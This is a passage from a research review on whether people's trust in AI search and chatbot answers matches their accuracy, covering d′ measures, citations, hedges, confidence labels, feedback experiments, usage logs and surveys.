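| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A's discrimination loss is zero only because someone who accepts everything makes no choices to get wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help, and explanations of the AI's answers did not clearly improve their performance. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than they should have, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Urging users to be more sceptical would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

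In another of the three, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people and AI complement each other.

The method's weak point is its benchmark, because researchers have to estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from the available information. When every case is different, the simplest estimate in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answers in advance. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. For a grounded answer, the available information includes the cited pages. If those pages are out of date, nobody could detect the error from them, and researchers using a benchmark of 1,000 would blame users for mistakes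 they couldn't have caught.

### When errors are rare

All these measures except calibration error need a good number of wrong answers, and better assistants supply fewer of them. Suppose a study collects 2,000 judgments and users accept about half of the wrong answers. The margin of error on that half depends on how many wrong answers they saw:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers judged | Margin of error |
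|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 22 points |
| 9% | 180 | 7 points |
| 30% | 600 | 4 points |

When 1% of answers are wrong, a user group that accepts 95% of correct answers could have a d′ from about 1.1 to 2.2. Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take 60,000 judgments. Even these margins understate the uncertainty if each person makes many judgments, because one careless participant then accounts for several of the accepted errors.

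Measuring one person's discrimination is harder still. Someone who judges 20 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time will typically see two errors. If they accept or reject both, z becomes infinite and d′ can't be calculated. A common remedy is to add half a count to the number accepted and a whole one to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI from human teammates:

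corrected rate = (number accepted + 0.5) ÷ (total + 1)

The correction works badly when correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. User A accepted all 900 correct answers and all 100 wrong ones, so A did not discriminate between them. After the correction, A's acceptance rates are 99.94% and 99.50%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. This is above zero only because the totals are unequal. Scaling the added counts to the number of correct and wrong answers would make d′ zero.

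Researchers usually add errors or pick questions that the AI got wrong. In the CSIRO study, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The AI that judged hotel reviews was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Palod and colleagues also used an accuracy of 50%, because if an AI is nearly always right, users who trust every answer do well and every kind of explanation looks good.

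Some results from such studies can't be carried over to a real product. Palod and colleagues report that "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 41% for people who saw arguments on both sides. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and these people had accepted correct and wrong answers each at the same rate as in the study, false trust would have been about 7%.

In theory d′ avoids this problem, because H and F are each calculated within one kind of answer. But that holds only if people judge answers the same way whether errors are common or rare, and they may not. Someone who has just caught three mistakes in ten answers has good reason to read the next one closely. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people who received image classifications from a mock AI noticed when its advice got worse. Their trust fell and didn't fully recover when the advice improved.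 Judging by the data, such shifts need either long exposure or frequent errors, and planting errors makes them frequent. A study with 30% errors may therefore overstate how many mistakes people would catch in daily use, when they have stopped expecting any.

Plausible wrong answers written by researchers may also be easier or harder to spot than an assistant's real mistakes. Using real mistakes avoids this problem, but someone has to find them first. Researchers could also vary the error rate between groups to see how much behaviour changes as errors become rarer.

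### Correct or supported

Researchers comparing trust with accuracy also have to decide whether an accurate answer is a correct one or a supported one, because a user's trust may fit one standard and not the other. In Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews, 91% of answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A user who gave every overview a 91% chance of being correct would be well calibrated about correctness, but if they also assumed that the links fully supported 91% of the overviews, they would overestimate support by more than 40 percentage points.

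Users can also rank differently depending on whether their trust is compared with the correctness of answers or with the support sources give them. Suppose that sources support 600 of the 900 correct answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. User D opens every link and accepts only the answers that the sources support. D judges support perfectly but accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.95 for correctness. On correctness, D scores lower than User C, who may never have opened a link.

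Users don't agree on what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly use AI tools and showed them designs in which a chatbot gave its confidence as a percentage. Some took the percentage as the probability that the response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate. One thought it meant that the response was "100% accurate to what the source said". Several switched between meanings during the interview. If participants in an experiment interpret the percentage in these different ways when they rate an answer, researchers can't tell whether a rating of 90% is too high.

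Some systems mix the two standards. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a retrieval system that reports its level of certainty to users. Its fullest version estimates certainty from how similar the question, the retrieved text and the answer are in meaning. Under its instructions, the model should be less certain of an answer's "factual correctness" if the answer is unlike the retrieved text. But similarity to a text is at best a sign that the text supports the answer. If the town's assistant repeated the old leaflet's closing time, its answer would closely match both the question and the leaflet. CERTA's method would probably give that answer a high score, and a visitor who relied on the score would be confident in the wrong time.

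## Do citations and warnings bring trust closer to accuracy?

Citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones when the cited sources contain good evidence and people read them. But most people don't open citations, and an unopened citation can make even a wrong answer look more dependable. Warnings that an answer may be wrong tend to make people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers.

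Some experiments seem to show that citations mislead people, and others that they help. The results disagree partly because some researchers measured only how much people trusted the answers, while others measured whether people trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones.

### Citations that people don't open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject they liked. Participants saw answers with no citations, one or five, depending on their group, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Software found the cited pages after the chatbot had answered, by searching Google for the text of the answer, so the chatbot hadn't used them. Some participants instead saw citations to pages found for other people's questions.

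Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their estimates support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13, which is small enough to be chance. However, few participants could have known which kind they had. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). An irrelevant citation can't lower someone's trust if they haven't looked at it, so most of the gap between relevant and random citations probably comes from differences between the groups of people. If so, an unread citation adds about 0.3 to 0.4 points whether or not it is relevant.

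People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they had doubts, or the web address may have given them doubts. Finding an irrelevant citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

Li and Aral ran a much larger test of the same idea, showing their 4,927 participants answers from Google's AI Overviews with or without reference links. Some of the links were broken or invented, but these raised trust about as much as valid links did. The effect of links was stronger among people without a college degree. It was clear for only three of the nine questions, which were about AI replacing jobs, civilian oversight of the police and government policy on inflation.

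Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a small study in which they watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they had to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the assistant, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source.

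Neither of the two large experiments shows that citations made people believe wrong answers more often, because Ding and colleagues didn't grade the chatbot's answers, and Li and Aral didn't compare trust in right and wrong ones. If most of the answers were right and people had trusted them too little, a small rise in trust could have brought trust closer to accuracy.

### Sources that help people catch errors

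Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each of these four formats.

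The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column, which follows from the other two, gives their discrimination as d′:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

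Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, while explanations alone made them agree more with both. Where d′ is negative, people found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the benefit of adding sources to a bare answer is clear, but the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

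As in the CSIRO study, the best design depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when shown only sources and 51.5% when shown sources and explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, these figures would have been about 69% and 74%.

Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Researchers who measured only confidence might have concluded that sources raise it regardless of accuracy. The results of Kim and colleagues don't contradict those of Ding and colleagues or Li and Aral, because the same links can raise confidence in wrong answers and still help people reject some of them.

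Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

When Theta got a question wrong, even people who opened a source got it wrong 63% of the time. This may be partly because of how Kim and colleagues collected the sources. For each wrong answer, they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why that answer was correct, and used pages from its reply. The pages were real and mostly accurate, but a search for reasons to believe a wrong answer may not turn up the page that most clearly refutes it.

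Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

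Citations can also help people judge claims about data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that cited the steps of the analysis behind its claims and showed them in a floating window. In one experiment, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with the underlying computer code or no explanation. The researchers think the window made the evidence easier to follow than the code did. Similarly, people in the CSIRO study caught more errors when they saw relevant passages next to the answer than when they saw a model's explanation.

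### Notes that name an answer's faults

Łajewska and Balog found a much larger improvement, but they told participants what was wrong with the worse answer. When people saw notes on each answer's quality, they trusted the better of the two answers more in 165 of the 300 comparisons, up from 84 without them.

The study tested three kinds of note, each in 100 comparisons. Notes on the better answers listed supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or said that the answer covered several aspects of the topic. Notes on the worse answers stated the fault plainly. One began, "The response has no traceable origin", and another said that the answer covered only one aspect of the topic and listed what it had left out. Participants switched from the worse answer to the better one 27 times with notes about individual statements, 23 times with notes about sources and 19 times with notes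 about coverage.

The study had only 21 crowd workers, so a few people's habits could have shaped the result. Participants also judged each pair twice, with the notes added the second time, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted them to choose. Even so, in 135 of 300 comparisons they didn't come to favour the better answer. Some participants thought sources didn't matter for questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

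In this study, Łajewska and Balog defined better answers as those that drew on relevant passages or covered more of the topic, rather than by whether each statement was true. The notes may therefore have brought trust closer to how well sources support an answer without bringing it closer to correctness.

Some of these notes would be easy to add to a real assistant. The software records whether it ran a search, so it can show users a note when an answer has no sources. It would be much harder to warn a visitor that the museum's closing time comes from an outdated leaflet, and an assistant that could detect this reliably would use the current page instead.

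### How links can help and harm at once

A link can make people more willing to accept an answer even if they don't open it, but the linked page can help only those who read it. Suppose a user accepts 90 of every 100 wrong answers when there are no links. Links make the answers look more dependable, so the user now accepts 95% of those in which they haven't found an error. They open a link for one answer in ten, and the page exposes the error in a wrong answer 60% of the time. Of 100 wrong answers, the user catches 6 and accepts 95% of the other 94, or about 89, which is almost as many as without links.

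If the user opens links for one answer in four, about the rate in the experiment with Theta, they catch 15 errors and accept about 81. If they never open a link, they accept 95, more than they would accept if the answers had no links.

The quality of the cited pages also matters. Users can't tell from random or broken links which answers are right, although a user who opens one may notice that something is wrong. The experiments that found a benefit used mostly accurate, relevant evidence. The audits of Google's AI Overviews showed that real products don't always meet that standard.

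### "I'm not sure, but..."

A system can also tell users directly that it may be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

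People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less than people who saw no hedges (74.8% compared with 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI got 74.2% right, as good as any group, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

It would be easy to conclude that hedges help people recognise wrong answers, but these hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had placed them without regard to correctness. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group. These are averages estimated by a statistical model, so the values of d′ are rough:

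| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in the group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, a hedge made people agree less with both right and wrong answers. In the first-person group, discrimination was almost the same with and without a hedge. In the impersonal group, it was lower with a hedge, though the difference may be due to chance.

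But both groups that saw hedges were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the group that saw none, even when the answers were unhedged. Seeing hedges on some answers may have led people to check more of the AI's answers. People in the group that saw first-person hedges reported running their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. However, the groups didn't clearly differ in how much they used other sources, so the better performance may instead reflect differences between the people in each group.

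Better placement would have made the hedges more useful, but people would still have accepted many wrong answers. Suppose the AI had used a first-person hedge for every wrong answer and for no right ones, and people had reacted as they did in the experiment. They would have agreed with 92.2% of right answers and 48.0% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.47.

The wording also affected how people explained the AI's doubt. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed it to the system's limitations (20.7%, versus 7.4% in the impersonal group). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question. A few people thought the company was avoiding liability, and someone who believes that has little reason to read a hedge as a sign that a particular answer is wrong.

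### A hedge next to a citation

People often see expressions of doubt and citations together. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) combined the two in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants saw a chatbot's answers to quiz questions, with or without "I'm not sure", and could click a button to view a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

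Participants checked the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After checking, they accepted 57.8% of answers with a matching source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. This suggests that hedges could help by prompting people to open links they would otherwise ignore.

However, the evidence is very thin because only six people took part. The hedge lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by 6.6 when it matched, a difference of about two answers out of 60. The published averages are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants accepted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they couldn't have told the two apart without looking at the source.

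Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, but Sohn and colleagues didn't report acceptance separately for correct and incorrect ones. A participant who rejected an answer because its source was unrelated may have rejected a correct answer. The study therefore suggests that hedges help people notice missing support, but it doesn't show whether they help people notice errors.

### Confidence labels and certainty scores

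The largest test of confidence labels found that they moved people's opinions slightly, whether the answer was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people in the US one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. In the wrong version of the plant answer, the chatbot recommended watering every day, although snake plants need little water. Some screenshots showed the chatbot's confidence, for example with a label, a percentage or a phrase like "Plant experts agree". Others showed only source icons or no indicator.

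People who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence rated the accuracy of its answers at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the chatbot's stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. There was no sign that the effect of high confidence differed between right and wrong answers, so it made wrong answers more believable too.

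Accurate confidence labels would have helped only a little. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time. If every right answer had been labeled high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, that figure would have been about 59%. People might pay more attention to labels in practice, because these participants had no decision to make and couldn't open the sources.

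After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a clear difference to trust. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong.

Users might also rely on labels instead of checking answers themselves. In one of the team's interviews, a participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants wanted to see the relevant excerpt from the source so they could judge the evidence themselves.

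Di Scala and colleagues tested CERTA, the retrieval system that reports its own certainty, on a set of 30 questions, but they have no user results. Each question was paired with text that contained all, part or none of the answer. An ordinary retrieval system answered "I don't know" 106 times. Asking the model to be honest about its certainty raised this to 124, and adding a score for how closely the text matched the question raised it to 149. The most elaborate version, with three scores, gave that answer 142 times.

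"I don't know" was often a sensible reply, because many of the questions, such as whether witty jokes are better than slapstick, had no objective answer. But more abstention isn't always better. When the text contained the needed information, GPT-4.1 gave 22 confident answers out of 30 without the matching score and only 12 with it. Users could also misread the score as the chance of being right. Only identical texts score 1, so scores tend to be around 0.5, and a score of 0.59 doesn't mean a 59% chance of being right.

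### Highlighting and disclaimers

Some designs mark the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving one rating for the whole. Li and Aral highlighted low-certainty text in orange and, in one version, high-certainty text in green. They designed the marks to be independent of the information in the answer. Both versions lowered trust, and the orange-only version lowered it more. Li and Aral conclude that showing either high or low certainty reduces trust, but they never tested green alone, so the orange text may have caused the whole drop. People also spent less time on highlighted answers, although warnings are meant to make them look more closely.

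*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports another large experiment, in which marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked text was reliable. A more structured display, which showed uncertainty about the relations in an answer, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of looking for outside evidence.

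General disclaimers haven't done much better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but none generally made people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision.

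A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A banner saying only that it was an AI made no clear difference to how they saw it. Banners that warned about its flattery made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice, so a questionnaire alone would have made these warnings look successful.

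### Which designs improved discrimination?

The designs that improved discrimination, or at least moved people towards better-supported answers, gave them accurate information about the answer in front of them:

| Design | Did it reflect the answer's quality? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate sources that people could open | Yes | Better discrimination |
| Citations to the steps of a data analysis | Yes | Right claims seemed more accurate and wrong ones less so |
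| Notes naming an answer's faults | Yes | More trust in the better answer, in a small sample |
| Reference links, valid or invalid | No | More trust; discrimination not measured |
| Explanations arguing for the answer | No | More agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Hedges on half the answers | No | Less agreement with right and wrong answers |
| High or low confidence labels | No | Small shifts in belief, whether answers were right or wrong |
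| Orange and green highlighting | No | Less trust; discrimination not measured |

Researchers deliberately made the hedges, labels and highlights in the lower half of the table uninformative to isolate the effect of the warning itself. A real assistant could base its warnings on the model's confidence, which separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance but far from perfectly. Such warnings should help more than the ones in these experiments, but less than perfectly placed hedges and labels are estimated to help.

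## Does trust follow accuracy in repeated and everyday use?

People learn to follow a reliable AI adviser more than an unreliable one, but only when they find out which of its answers were right. In everyday use, they rarely do. Researchers have records of what people ask and surveys of how much they say they trust the answers, but neither shows whether the answers were right.

### Learning from an adviser's record

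In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record. Each participant answered 30 questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and free to make things up.

On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered. The table shows how many people switched to the language model's answer on the fifth question:

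| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback after each answer? | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

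When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no clear difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the better one, though the gap could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways.

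In Experiment 3, every adviser argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question. The 67% who followed the adviser with the perfect record therefore gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% of people who had the same adviser but no feedback. People who got feedback had learned that the adviser was reliable, which was true on average, and this made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Users of an assistant that is nearly always right are in a similar position.

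People without feedback noticed some errors. In the conversations on the first four questions of Experiment 3, they switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time if it disagreed with them and was right, and 48% if it disagreed and was wrong. But those who had resisted a wrong adviser were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That caution would be reasonable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

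Trust also started high. In Experiment 4, 83% of people switched the first time the language model disagreed with them, compared with 50% for a human adviser. The 83% was high partly because the model was usually right in those first conversations. After four right answers, 90% switched. That increase could be chance, but a comparison that adjusted for how often the model was right showed a larger rise, from 74% to 90%. A good record made little difference for human advisers, perhaps because they often explained correct answers badly.

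### Does opening a source work as feedback?

The advisers in these experiments argued for an assigned side and cited no documents, and participants had agreed not to look anything up. The results therefore apply to grounded assistants only if opening a source gives users feedback by showing them whether the answer was right.

A current, clearly written page can help a visitor's trust follow the assistant's accuracy. But an outdated page, such as an old museum leaflet, would lead the visitor to trust the assistant more after an error.

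Users may also go a long time without seeing an error. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, a user opens a source for one answer in ten, and opening the source reveals 60% of errors. The user discovers an error in 0.09 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.54% of answers, or about one in 185. At five questions a day, that is roughly one error every five weeks. By comparison, the participants with the worst adviser learned of four errors in four questions, and many still followed its advice on the fifth.

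People also get feedback on an answer from what happens next, as when a visitor who was told a museum is open finds it locked. But a diet or a career decision can take years to show results, and many other things affect the outcome. Some questions, including many about history, never get a clear answer.

### Feedback and payment

Feedback may also help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

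Participants could consult a chatbot that was secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5% of those where it was instructed to give the wrong one. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65%).

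In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The last column, which follows from the other two, gives their discrimination as d′:

| | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
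| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

This is a large improvement, although people still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused it, because the same people received both.

Paying people for accuracy had a modest effect by itself in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the researchers asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that usually got them wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and said "I don't know" to 44%. With AI, these figures fell to 9% and 3%, and payment raised them only to 16% and 8%.

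The type of question may explain part of the difference. Someone who is paid to think harder can work out the price of a ball, but has to remember or look up the colour of a uniform in a film. Many questions to search assistants are more like the film questions, so even motivated users need a source they can check.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They accept that deferring to a system that is usually better can be sensible, although the term suggests poor judgment. Their participants couldn't see the instructions that made the chatbot wrong, and had little reason to expect so many errors. Still, participants who said they trusted AI more also adopted more of its wrong answers, so stated trust predicted overreliance in this study.

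### What conversation records show

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot exchanges in which people asked their own questions. When users replied to an answer that they could have checked, they questioned it 28.7% of the time, for example by checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

Software found wording that invoked research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the detections in a small sample were correct. Correcting for this gives about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

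Missing data could explain part of the gap. Perplexity cites web pages, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a web address. In the available Perplexity records, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording have no source attached. Users may have seen links that the saved copies left out, so the 1.33% doesn't show how often assistants provided links.

The records also give a rough idea of whether users become warier after questioning an answer. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin allowed for that in conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, their estimates ranged from about zero to eight points, depending on the method. Even a real increase wouldn't prove that users had learned to distrust the assistant, since they may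 have been repeating an unresolved objection.

These findings are hard to compare with accuracy because the records contain no clicks, a language model assigned the labels, and nobody checked whether the answers, or the users who challenged them, were right. If 9% of the answers were wrong, users who questioned 28.7% of all answers could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors.

Some companies and research institutes record clicks on sources. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, a grounded assistant for researchers. In its question-answering tool, clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper. The click rate rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries, and Haddad and colleagues conclude that users learn to verify claims.

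They may be right, but people also open excerpts because a paper interests them. Only people who kept using the tool made a fourth query, and the study didn't test whether the answers were accurate. Users did react strongly to system errors, which are visible to them in a way that a normal-looking wrong answer is not. New users whose first query ended in a system error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first query worked.

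### What people say in surveys

Surveys cover more of the public than experiments or conversation records. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers 5,153 US adults surveyed in August 2025. Press Gazette and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives newer figures from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, on chatbots rather than search summaries.

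| Survey | Reported use | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | 54% saw an AI search answer in the past week | 50% of those who had seen them trusted them |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 65% saw AI search summaries at least sometimes | 53% of those who had seen them had some trust or more, and 6% had a lot |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | 10% used chatbots for news each week | 20% of all respondents trusted chatbot answers, and 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news |

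People read AI search summaries without trusting them much. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the summaries at the top of search results. The low trust doesn't show that people underestimate how accurate the summaries are, because "some trust" doesn't correspond to a particular level of accuracy. Someone who thinks a summary is 90% likely to be right might choose "some" because they would still check anything about their health.

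The 2026 figures also depend heavily on who is counted. The Decoder reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but only 4% regularly click through to the sources. According to iMEdD Lab, the 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the figure is 42%, according to Press Gazette. The two figures are consistent, since 42% of the 10% who use chatbots for news each week is about 4% of all respondents.

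People seem to click on sources less often than they say they do. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. If those people clicked a link in only half of the overviews they saw, and saw as many overviews as everyone else, about 16% of visits would include a click. A study of actual visits recorded a click on one of an overview's first three links in only 1%. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also said they verified everything a model wrote, yet they accepted its summaries uncritically.

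### What each kind of evidence can establish

| | Experiments | Conversation and click records | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Usually the researchers' | The users' own | General habits |
| Whether each answer was right | Usually known | Usually unknown | Unknown |
| Checking | Observed, but in an artificial setting | Messages or clicks, rarely both | As people remember it |
| Cause and effect | Yes, with random assignment | Rarely | Rarely |
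| People | Often students or paid volunteers | Users of particular products | Closest to the general public |

The experiments are good evidence that feedback changes how far people follow an AI, but they can't show how often users get feedback in daily life. Conversation records could show that, if they included clicks and someone had graded the answers. Surveys show who uses AI answers and how people describe their trust, which helps researchers judge whether the participants in other studies are typical.

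Some studies combine these strengths. The field experiment that hid AI Overviews from some people used random assignment and participants' own searches, but it didn't grade the answers.

### A study that would join them

A fuller study would follow people's own questions for several months, record which sources they open, grade the answers and find out what happened afterwards. Researchers already have methods for most of this. A browser extension can save each question, answer and link. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a field experiment on a news site's AI search, counted an article a reader opened as a cited source if the AI had cited it earlier in the same session. This rule is slightly too broad, because the reader may have reached the article through an ordinary search result.

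Because errors are rare, the study would need many answers. If 1,000 people each contributed 20 answers and 9% were wrong, the researchers would have 1,800 errors to analyse.

Grading all 20,000 answers at four minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours. A judge model could reduce the work. If it flagged 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, it would flag about 2,530 in total. People could grade those and a random 2,000 of the others in about 300 hours. The random sample would let them estimate how many errors the judge had missed. Graders would have to record separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it.

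Participants would estimate how likely an answer was to be right before deciding whether to use it, but only for a small share of answers, because asking about every one would probably make them check more than usual. A week later, they would report what they had done and how it had turned out.

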